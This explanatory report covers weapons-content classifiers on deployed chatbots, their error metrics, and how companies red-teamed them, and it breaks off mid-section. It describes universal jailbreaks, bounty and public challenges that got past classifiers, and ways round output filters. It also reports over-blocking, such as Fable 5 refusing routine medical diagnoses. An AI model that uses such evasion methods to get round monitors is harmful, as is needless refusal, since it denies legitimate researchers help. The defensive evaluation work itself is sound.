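# Mass-casualty weapons classifiers in deployed chatbots: how they work, what they miss, and how they are evaluated

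## What a weapons classifier is and how its errors are counted

A weapons classifier is an automated system that runs beside an AI chatbot and scores text for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which can cause mass casualties. CB means the first two only. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such systems on their most capable models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of those models, describes the company's classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect a request for restricted biology help or a harmful answer. A high score triggers a response from the provider, ranging from a second automated check to a ban.

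Providers report on these systems mostly in percentages, and two percentages that look alike can measure quite different things.

### Refusal training and the separate classifier

As a first protection, developers train a chatbot on examples to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the July 2025 safety document (or "system card") for a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and operates software, gives the two rules of that training for biology: refuse every request for help with weaponization, and never give detailed, actionable help on topics that have both peaceful and hostile uses. With this training alone, the model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant doctorates, and to 96.9% of a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic. Other safeguards, including classifiers, have to catch the rest.

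Some of that remainder comes from jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study of detectors for cyberattack requests, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) add monitoring because current training does not make refusals robust enough.

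A second layer of protection helps most when it fails on different prompts from the first. In an invented example, a set of jailbreaks defeats the chatbot's refusal training 10% of the time and the classifier 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attempts get past both. If the classifier fails only on prompts that also defeat the refusal training, 5% get past both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as the reason for training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers: "to decorrelate our safeguards".

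Because the classifier is a separate program, a provider can also change it without retraining the chatbot. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with a different level of safeguards. Some vetted customers get an exemption, also called trusted access, which lets them use a model with some or all classifiers loosened or turned off. Some models have never had a weapons classifier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists real-time classifiers only for its stronger models. The baseline protections it lists for weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, include refusal training, usage rules and reporting channels.

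### Where a classifier sits and what follows a flag

An input classifier scores the user's prompt and can stop a request before the chatbot writes anything. An output classifier scores the answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that uses both. The name refers to a constitution, a set of written rules on allowed and restricted content. The developers use these rules to generate artificial training examples.

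Some replies look harmless unless read alongside the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in small batches as the chatbot produces it, using the conversation so far as context each time.

All of these run on text. A probe is a small classifier that instead runs on the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the text. Since the chatbot computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Developers often arrange classifiers in a cascade, where one that needs little computation screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more.

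Offline monitoring takes place after the conversation. The *Risk Report* notes that offline classifiers can outperform live ones, because nobody is waiting for a reply, so the provider can use more computation on each case. But by then the user already has the answer. By February 2026 Anthropic had reduced its emphasis on offline monitoring, which it had not found "actionable enough to prioritize".

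The consequences of a flag vary just as much. In GPT-6 Astra, a suspicious activation pattern pauses the text on the user's screen while a second system checks it, and the text then resumes or stops for good. In Fable 5, the software sends the flagged request to a less capable model, Opus 5, which answers instead. After repeated or serious flags, OpenAI may order a deeper automated review and in some cases a manual one, switch the account to stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company may notify law enforcement in egregious cases.

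These consequences determine how many mistakes a provider can tolerate. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage of a cascade can raise more false alarms because a flag there only sends the exchange to a better classifier. A false alarm does far more damage if it closes an account.

### Why these weapons, and why biology most of all

Of the many crimes chatbots can assist with, providers single out making CBRN weapons because a single success could kill a great many people, and because the need for expertise is one of the things that has kept most people from making them. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a model crosses Amazon's threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction adds materially to what public tools and research offer, in a way that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such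 a weapon.

Within the group, developers work most on biological weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, names bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity as the areas where developers have put most effort into safeguards. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and uses biological tests as the indicator for both. Anthropic likewise gives top priority to pathogens with pandemic potential.

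Biology is also hard to police because so much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

OpenAI's 2025 scheme for sorting biological content has three main levels. The top one, weaponization, covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use covers meaningful help with designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating agent, which OpenAI says could include work on vaccines and medicines. Low-risk dual-use covers general explanations that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work. Most of the problems arise at the middle level, because a rule strict enough to stop an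 attacker will also stop a vaccine developer.

### Threshold, detection rate, false positives and precision

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the system acts on scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. A concerning conversation is either flagged (a true positive, TP) or missed (a false negative, FN), and a harmless one is either flagged (a false positive, FP) or let through (a true negative, TN). *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the formulas for the first three measures below. The fourth, the flag rate, is the number of flagged conversations divided by the number of all conversations.

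The last column uses invented figures. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are concerning. The classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | Share of concerning items that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | about 5,000 / 9,999,900 = 0.05% |
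| Precision | Share of flagged items that are concerning | TP / (TP + FP) | 95 / 5,095 = 1.9% |
| Flag rate | Share of all traffic that the classifier flags | (TP + FP) / all | 5,095 / 10,000,000 = 0.051% |

This classifier catches nearly all concerning conversations and wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless ones. Yet under 2% of its flags are correct, so a reviewer would read about 54 flagged conversations for each concerning one. Concerning conversations are so rare that the false flags from ten million harmless conversations far outnumber the 95 correct flags. If 100,000 of the 10 million conversations were concerning, the classifier's precision would be about 95% at the same error rates.

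Saito and Rehmsmeier show the effect with a 20-item example, in which a classifier has a detection rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. With ten positives and ten negatives, precision is 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, it drops to 0.33, although the detection and false-positive rates are unchanged. Precision on a test set rich in dangerous examples is therefore weak evidence of precision in live traffic.

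Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. These figures, also invented, apply three settings to the same 10 million conversations:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Concerning missed | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.005% | 30 | 500 | 12% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

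Going from the middle setting to the low one catches four more concerning conversations and flags 45,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile is a matter of judgment, which depends on how much harm a missed conversation could lead to and what happens to the people whose harmless conversations are flagged.

Developers have chosen differently. For the first stage of its 2025 system, OpenAI required a detection rate of at least 0.95 and accepted lower precision. The classifier reached a detection rate of 0.96 and a precision of 0.74. Kramár and colleagues, working on cyber misuse, chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

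The final system in that last study flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's live traffic. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the flag rate is very close to the false-positive rate, and the study uses it much like one. The flag rate doesn't measure detection, because a program that flagged one conversation in 2,000 at random would have the same rate.

Detection rates are harder to measure because nobody knows how many concerning conversations live traffic contains. Developers estimate them on collections of known bad examples, or use red teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat the safeguard. The results depend on which examples the developers collected or how skilled the testers were.

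An error rate also depends on whether it counts messages, conversations or users. A false-positive rate of 0.05% per message becomes about 1% per conversation over twenty messages, if the errors are independent. Anthropic expects that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, which gives a classifier many chances to catch the attack. If its misses were random, a classifier that missed half of all dangerous messages would let twenty in a row through about once in a million tries. Misses are not random, because a universal jailbreak that works on one message will probably work on the next. Anthropic therefore gives priority to jailbreaks that work across questions without degrading the answers.

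### Topic, content and intent

All these measures depend on an agreed meaning of "concerning", which can mean at least three things. A classifier may detect a topic, such as virology, or harmful content, meaning text that would help someone make or obtain a weapon. A provider may instead want to know the user's intent.

Whether a flag counts as an error depends on whether the classifier is meant to detect a topic, restricted content or hostile intent. A student who asks how vaccines work only raises the topic, so flagging the question is correct for a topic classifier but a false positive for a content classifier. A vaccine developer who wants help with a failing virus culture is asking for restricted content without hostile intent, so a content classifier should flag the request but an intent classifier should not. Someone who writes of wanting to poison a town and then asks which university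 courses cover chemistry has shown intent, though the answer would contain nothing dangerous.

OpenAI's two-stage system checks a conversation's topic separately from its content. The first stage detects whether the conversation concerns biology at all, so its detection rate of 0.96 measures how many biology conversations it catches, not how many dangerous ones. The second stage, a reasoning model, classifies the content by the company's threat categories. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) describes a related separation for chemistry. One part of the safeguard gathers evidence about the compound, another classifies what the user wants done with it, and the system combines the two only when deciding whether to proceed. On its benchmark, the system stopped or held for review every operational request in the risk group and let through most requests for description or protective advice. Its developers have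 not yet tested it with live laboratory tools.

A dispute in July 2026 arose from confusion between topic and content. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused routine diagnoses of inherited metabolic diseases and questions from medical board exams, although Anthropic's documentation described a classifier for dual-use content that could help a malicious actor. Either the classifier was blocking queries far outside its stated scope or an undocumented safeguard was blocking them, and outside testing could not determine which. In August Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The refused exam questions were errors if judged by their content, but they were close to what Anthropic had planned under the broad standard it used at launch.

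The same August post defines a false positive as a flag on out-of-scope content, and it treats virology, toxicology and molecular design as in scope because they are dual-use. By that definition, blocking a request from a virologist with peaceful aims counts as a correct detection. Anthropic's false positives can therefore fall without such researchers getting any more help.

Intent is the hardest of the three to detect, because the evidence often lies outside the text. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked working scientists over use that could support biological weapons development. OpenAI looks for intent mainly at the account level and may act on dual-use requests if it sees signs of malice or a pattern of escalation. Such a pattern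 can stretch over weeks of conversations, but a classifier that scores one exchange at a time has no access to the earlier ones.

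## From general content filters to the first dedicated classifiers, 2022 to May 2025

AI companies had been filtering chatbot text for years before Anthropic published a design for a weapons classifier in January 2025. The earlier filters covered many kinds of harmful content but included little or nothing on weapons.

### General moderation filters

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the moderation model that OpenAI offered to outside developers. The model scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, but had no category for weapons. Some harmful content was too rare to provide enough training examples. Of the user prompts the team sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so the team had GPT-3 write artificial examples. Adding batches that people had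 labelled and inspected improved the model, but adding a larger batch with automatic labels, twice the size of the existing training set, made it worse.

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that developers could run beside a chatbot. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, argued that existing moderation tools suited chatbots badly because they did not distinguish a user asking for harmful help from a chatbot giving it, enforced one fixed policy, and ran on small models. Llama Guard checks prompts and answers as separate tasks, and it takes the list of forbidden categories as part of its input, so a developer can change the list without retraining.

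One of those categories, "Guns & Illegal Weapons", covered biological and chemical weapons along with firearms and explosives. It accounted for 166 of the 13,997 prompts that Meta's testers labelled, or about 1.2%. A quarter of the data was set aside for testing, so the model was trained on roughly 125 prompts about weapons of any kind.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, gave mass-casualty weapons their own category in a set of safety tests. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines the category, "indiscriminate weapons", as CBRN weapons plus high-yield explosives. An answer fails the test if it enables, encourages or endorses the creation of such a weapon, but passes if it only describes or gives facts about how people create one. *AILuminate* (2025), the first full version of the tests, keeps this distinction,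 which is hard to apply because a detailed enough description of how to make a weapon helps people make it.

The category soon spread to filters. Meta's *Llama Guard 3* lists "Indiscriminate Weapons" ninth of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced two new categories, for advice on wrongdoing and advice on violent wrongdoing, but neither is specific to CBRN.

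OpenAI still offered that model in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the violent category also covers references to obtaining a weapon. On OpenAI's public test data, that category scored 0.725 and sexual content scored 0.950, on a measure that averages precision over all detection rates and has a maximum of 1.

### Why these protections came to seem too weak

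By 2024 chatbots could answer science questions well enough for their refusals to matter, but the refusals were easy to get around. In May of that year the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) published tests of five widely used models. Several did about as well as people with doctorates on more than 600 expert-written questions in chemistry and biology.

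The institute then tried simple jailbreaks on four of the models. Each complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The jailbreaks didn't noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so an attacker could expect answers of about the normal quality.

General filters were not designed to stop such an opponent. For their tests, Vidgen and colleagues imagined a malicious user who knows little about causing harm, asks basic questions and doesn't use jailbreaks. They left more sophisticated attackers to future versions of the tests.

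In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from helping with a single kind of weapon. They found that refusal training, extra training on attacks, and input and output classifiers all fell short even on this narrower task.

Anthropic's researchers had another reason to look beyond refusal training. In early experiments, they trained a chatbot on successful attacks, but the protection did not reliably carry over to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

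### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that an Anthropic team designed to withstand universal jailbreaks without making the chatbot too slow, costly or prone to refusing. The team also wanted to be able to quickly change what the defence blocked as views of the danger changed.

The process starts with the constitution, which has a harmful list and a harmless list. In the version the team published for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals under the strictest treaty controls, and getting around controls on their sale. The harmless list is much longer. It includes everyday chemistry, such as cooking, medicines and school experiments, and unrelated subjects such as gardening. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as hacking and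 counterfeiting. These crimes count as harmless here because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content, and the chatbot's refusal training still applies to other harmful requests.

Including examples from the harmless list in the training data improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that has learned to give harmless chemistry low scores can run at a lower threshold, which catches more attacks, without raising more false alarms.

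The team turned the constitution into training data by using a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, to write prompts for every category and then answers to them. A second model removed any refusals, because a refusal labeled as harmful would train the classifier incorrectly.

Software then altered the examples without changing their meaning by translating them, rewording them, and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination. This is called data augmentation, and it exposes the classifier to many forms of the same request. In the team's tests, more varied alterations, more training data, and a larger underlying model generally made the classifier more robust.

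The team also added ordinary, harmless prompts and answers to reduce false positives. These came from outside contractors, not from customers' conversations.

The team used this data to train two language models as classifiers. The prompt classifier reads the user's whole input inside a template that describes the task, then predicts the next word, which is its verdict. The answer classifier reads only the chatbot's answer, so an attacker could evade it by having the chatbot disguise that answer. To counter this, the team also trained the prompt classifier to block prompts that would make the answer unintelligible on its own.

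Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a classifier that waited for the end would act too late. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. When this estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

To train the answer classifier, the team minimised this loss function:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

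Here *t* is the sequence of tokens in an answer *T* tokens long. The label *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the classifier's estimated probability, after the first *T′* tokens, that *y* is 1.

The main part of the formula is the sum on the right, which adds up a penalty called binary cross-entropy (BCE) over every token. The penalty grows as the estimate moves away from the label. If the answer is harmful, the penalty is about 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.3 for 0.1. Because the penalty applies at every token, training pushes the classifier to raise its estimate early in a harmful answer and keep it high.

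Many harmful answers begin with the same words as harmless ones. From the opening alone, the classifier can at best estimate how often answers that start this way turn out to be harmful, and the harmless answers, which are labeled 0, lower that estimate. The classifier can then revise the estimate as more text arrives.

The other term, NTP, is the standard penalty used in training language models for failing to predict the next token. Including it in the loss with weight λ makes the classifier less likely to fit its training examples too closely.

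The team also adjusted the training for live use, where the system cannot take back a decision to stop an answer, so the decision depends on the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone was unstable because the classifier learned from only one token in each answer. The team began by training on each token's score and shifted gradually to the highest score over the first three-quarters of training.

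In the team's comparisons, a classifier that produced a running score was less accurate than one that gave its verdict as a predicted word, on both prompts and answers. The team still used the running score for answers because it made stopping an answer midway much simpler.

### The first test: people against a prototype

Anthropic published two evaluations in January 2025, each of a different system. The first system was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard the same model.

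The team recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. The team invited 405 of the 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months, a description of how the system worked, and ten target questions. A jailbreak could pay up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

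To judge the submitted answers, Sharma and colleagues collected answers to the same questions from a helpful-only model and listed the key information in them. A language model then scored each submitted answer against the list. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average.

The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions at that level, and nine answered more than six. When the team required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

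The team's best estimate of the time spent is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the lower end of this range. The estimates may be too high because they rely partly on hours that participants reported themselves.

The main weakness of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot site. No company could sell such a service, and a classifier with a threshold that low is bound to stop more attacks than one customers would accept.

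Other features of the test affect the result in both directions. Participants earned their reward for answers with half the full detail, so they had little reason to go further. The team also found that several of the best reports succeeded more because of flaws in the grading than flaws in the classifiers. For example, very long answers gained points through volume alone. Four reports succeeded on one question and more than 30 on another, so a different choice of ten questions could have produced a different result.

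One report at first appeared to answer everything because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had raised a flag. The team didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, though a real attacker would have benefited from the error.

The team also compared the layers of protection on a random 10% sample of the participants' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% against the same model with refusal training. Adding the prompt classifier made the largest difference, reducing the rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get them past the safeguards.

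Sharma and colleagues later trained improved classifiers on the same CBRN constitution. These stopped more of the recorded attacks and wrongly flagged about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. But the participants had aimed their attacks at the prototype, and people attacking the improved classifiers might have done better.

The implications of such results for an actual weapons project depend on how many separate answers the attacker needs. The team illustrated this with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. With an unguarded chatbot, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the classifiers, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one 40% of the time. A step with a half-detailed answer succeeds 50% of the time, so the overall chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

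Over 50 steps, the chance of overall success falls from 7.7% to about two in a million, which the team describes as a reduction of five orders of magnitude. Over ten steps, under the same assumptions, it falls only from about 60% to 7%. The model also treats every step as independent, whereas a real attacker could notice a failure and ask again. The team presents the model as an illustration, not an estimate.

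### The second test: generated attacks against a different system

The best-known figures from January 2025 are for the second system. Its constitution covered only chemical weapons, and the team built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The classifiers protected a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024.

Software generated 10,000 attack prompts, without human red teamers, by combining published jailbreaks, methods that Anthropic's own testers had found, and text transformations. All the prompts were aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The team removed prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model, so that every remaining attack could work if nothing blocked it. A subset of 5,681 prompts used methods absent from the classifiers' training data.

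Adding the classifiers to the chatbot, which otherwise had only refusal training, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The bar for success was lower than in the first test, because an answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics found in unguarded answers, including at least two harmful ones.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the classifiers | All CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons only |
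| Model used to build them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts |
| Detail needed for success | Half the score of an unguarded model | A quarter of the topics, at least two of them harmful |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |

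The two columns describe different systems. People spent 3,000 hours attacking a system that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The later figure, a 0.38-point rise in refusals, belongs to a system that was tested only against automated attacks.

The 4.4% figure may also be somewhat optimistic. The team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its own dataset, within set limits on false positives, so new kinds of attack may get through more often. The test also mostly judged complete answers, whereas a live system has to stop an answer before the harmful part appears. In a check of 10,000 answers, the team found 117 (1.17%) that the classifier stopped only after they had revealed harmful information.

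In 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the team measured a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to show whether the true rise was closer to zero or well above 0.38 points. A rise of 0.38 points would mean 38,000 extra refusals in ten million conversations.

These refusals fall mainly on users who ask about chemistry, especially at an advanced level. The team took 1,000 conversations about chemistry from WildChat. The chatbot itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% on those from GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test.

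The team attributes this to a small model's limited understanding of science. Larger classifiers did generally make fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, but they cost more to run.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the second system added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, based on Anthropic's prices per token and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. Prompts in the sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so the prompt classifier processed about 97% of the text that the two classifiers handled and accounted for nearly all of the added cost. Anthropic aimed to reduce this cost with its successor system of January 2026.

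The team also tried simply asking a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as the classifier, with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. All three versions let more attacks through, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more than the dedicated classifiers.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by classifiers for chemical weapons, to answer eight questions. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people took part. The company based its analysis on the 339 who got past at least the first question. Together, those 339 people held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the test.

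Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, because the second method needed parts of the answer as input for the last question and substantial changes for some others. The other two methods did not meet the contest's definition. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

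The challenge therefore produced a universal jailbreak against a system of this type, which the first test had not. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four winners each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even with a method that worked on seven questions, getting an answer to the eighth took at least three more hours. By comparison, the simple jailbreaks that AISI had used nine months earlier worked on almost every question within five attempts.

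The setting helped the attackers in two ways. They learned within moments from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have studied the attacks and adapted.

The grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on one question. By Anthropic's count, only 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run.

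Anthropic also argues that successful jailbreaks tend to make the answers worse. It compared the winning answers with those of an unguarded model and described the unguarded model's scores as consistently much higher. Its figures support this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbreak answers scored slightly better, 4.8 points against 4.4. Across all eight questions, the jailbreak answers averaged about 4.8 and the unguarded model's answers about 7.0. Much of the gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they had passed a question, as Anthropic acknowledges, so it isn't good evidence of how much detail a patient attacker could get.

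### Claude Opus 4 and the scope of the first deployment

The classifiers went into regular service in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to a stricter standard of protection, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. The standard also applies if the company can't show that a model is far enough below that point.

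Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter standard. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, but expected that a future model might. Applying the standard early let the company test and refine the protections before they became essential. It could still loosen them if Opus 4 proved less capable than feared.

The earlier red teaming was only indirect evidence for the new classifiers. Anthropic points out that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be less robust. The challenge was about chemical weapons, while most of the tests before Opus 4's release dealt with biology.

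In those tests, the company applied known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions to produce 10,000 prompts, and the new system blocked 99.7% of them. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier red teaming, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the original thousands of hours of red teaming. People wrote those attacks to beat an older version, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the new system would handle attacks designed to beat it.

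Anthropic checked separately whether the classifiers covered the right subjects. The classifiers blocked every item from the company's own trial of planning a biological attack. They also blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on these two sets because their creators had left out the most dangerous material. The two percentages also roughly indicate how much advanced virology the classifiers blocked.

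Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to respond quickly. It has a language model write many variations on a newly discovered attack, then trains the classifier on them. The company tried this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming, divided by date. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%.

The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to produce and another one to two hours to evaluate, though putting it into service could take days. It also wrongly flagged more harmless graduate-level biology questions, 21.5% compared with 17.9% before. Anthropic believed that more examples of harmless advanced biology would correct this. Without that correction, each repair could leave biologists with slightly less help.

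Besides the classifiers, Anthropic ran offline monitoring, paid outsiders for reporting universal jailbreaks, hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them, and gave some vetted customers exemptions.

Anthropic intended the new protections only to keep the model from assisting with long, end-to-end CBRN weapons projects in ways that go beyond what people could already do without a language model. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

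It was equally explicit that the measures are not meant to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons or to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. They are also not meant to keep people from learning single, widely available facts, such as the formula of a chemical agent, although they may sometimes do so. A tester who gets one such fact out of the model has therefore not shown that the system failed at its stated purpose.

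Anthropic chose this scope because it expected that a non-expert would need prolonged help, but it was not certain of that. A person might get a complete plan from the model quickly and then carry it out alone. The company accepted that its protection was weaker against people who need only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon other than those it had focused on. It thought both were less likely than the long projects it had prepared for.

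## How OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta built their own detection, from mid-2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, two months after Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI already had a monitor on two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, the monitor looked for prompts about dangerous materials and had the models withhold advice that could help an attacker.

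ChatGPT agent got a more elaborate system because it was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines this level, commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and applied the label as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Opus 4.

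OpenAI expected an attacker to question the model persistently over weeks or months, so it built one set of checks to block individual answers and another to find accounts that made repeated attempts.

### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

The blocking system has two stages. A small, fast topic classifier checks whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, the system passes the text to a reasoning monitor, a language model that works through a problem in steps before giving a result. The monitor sorts the chatbot's answer into OpenAI's written categories of weaponization, high-risk dual-use and low-risk dual-use content, which determines whether the user can see it.

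The system covers all of ChatGPT agent's traffic and runs several times in each turn. It scans the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools, and the final answer. The tool calls need checking because an agent that browses the web can bring in text that neither the user nor the model wrote.

Like Anthropic's later cascade, this arrangement saves computation, because most conversations have nothing to do with biology. If 2% of conversations concerned biology (an invented figure) and the topic classifier performed at its published error rates, it would pass only about 2.6% of all conversations to the reasoning monitor.

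### What the two sets of figures measure

OpenAI tested the two stages separately, on different material:

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from all other subjects | Separate restricted biology from other biology |
| Test set | Prompts and answers that represent live traffic | Past jailbreaks that an earlier version missed, and borderline cases |
| Source of the labels | Software | Biology experts, who cross-checked one another |
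| Detection rate | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The topic classifier's detection rate measures agreement with software-generated labels. Nearly all of the biology in ordinary traffic is harmless. The classifier's precision matters little to users, because a false alarm only uses some computation in the reasoning monitor.

The reasoning monitor determines what gets blocked, so its errors affect users. OpenAI made its test deliberately hard, so the monitor would probably miss less than 16% of more straightforward dangerous requests. But the test used only jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about, and the monitor could do worse on a new method.

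Precision of 64.7% means that about 35 of every 100 flags on this test were wrong. OpenAI published no false-positive rate, which can't be calculated without knowing how much of the test set was restricted content. If half was restricted, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless examples. If only a tenth was, it wrongly flagged about 5%. The harmless examples were mostly close calls, so neither percentage would apply to an ordinary question about biology.

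OpenAI acknowledges that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

### How the detection rates combine

The system blocks a dangerous answer only if the topic classifier passes it on and the reasoning monitor then flags it. If the misses of the two stages are independent, the combined detection rate is the product of the separate rates:

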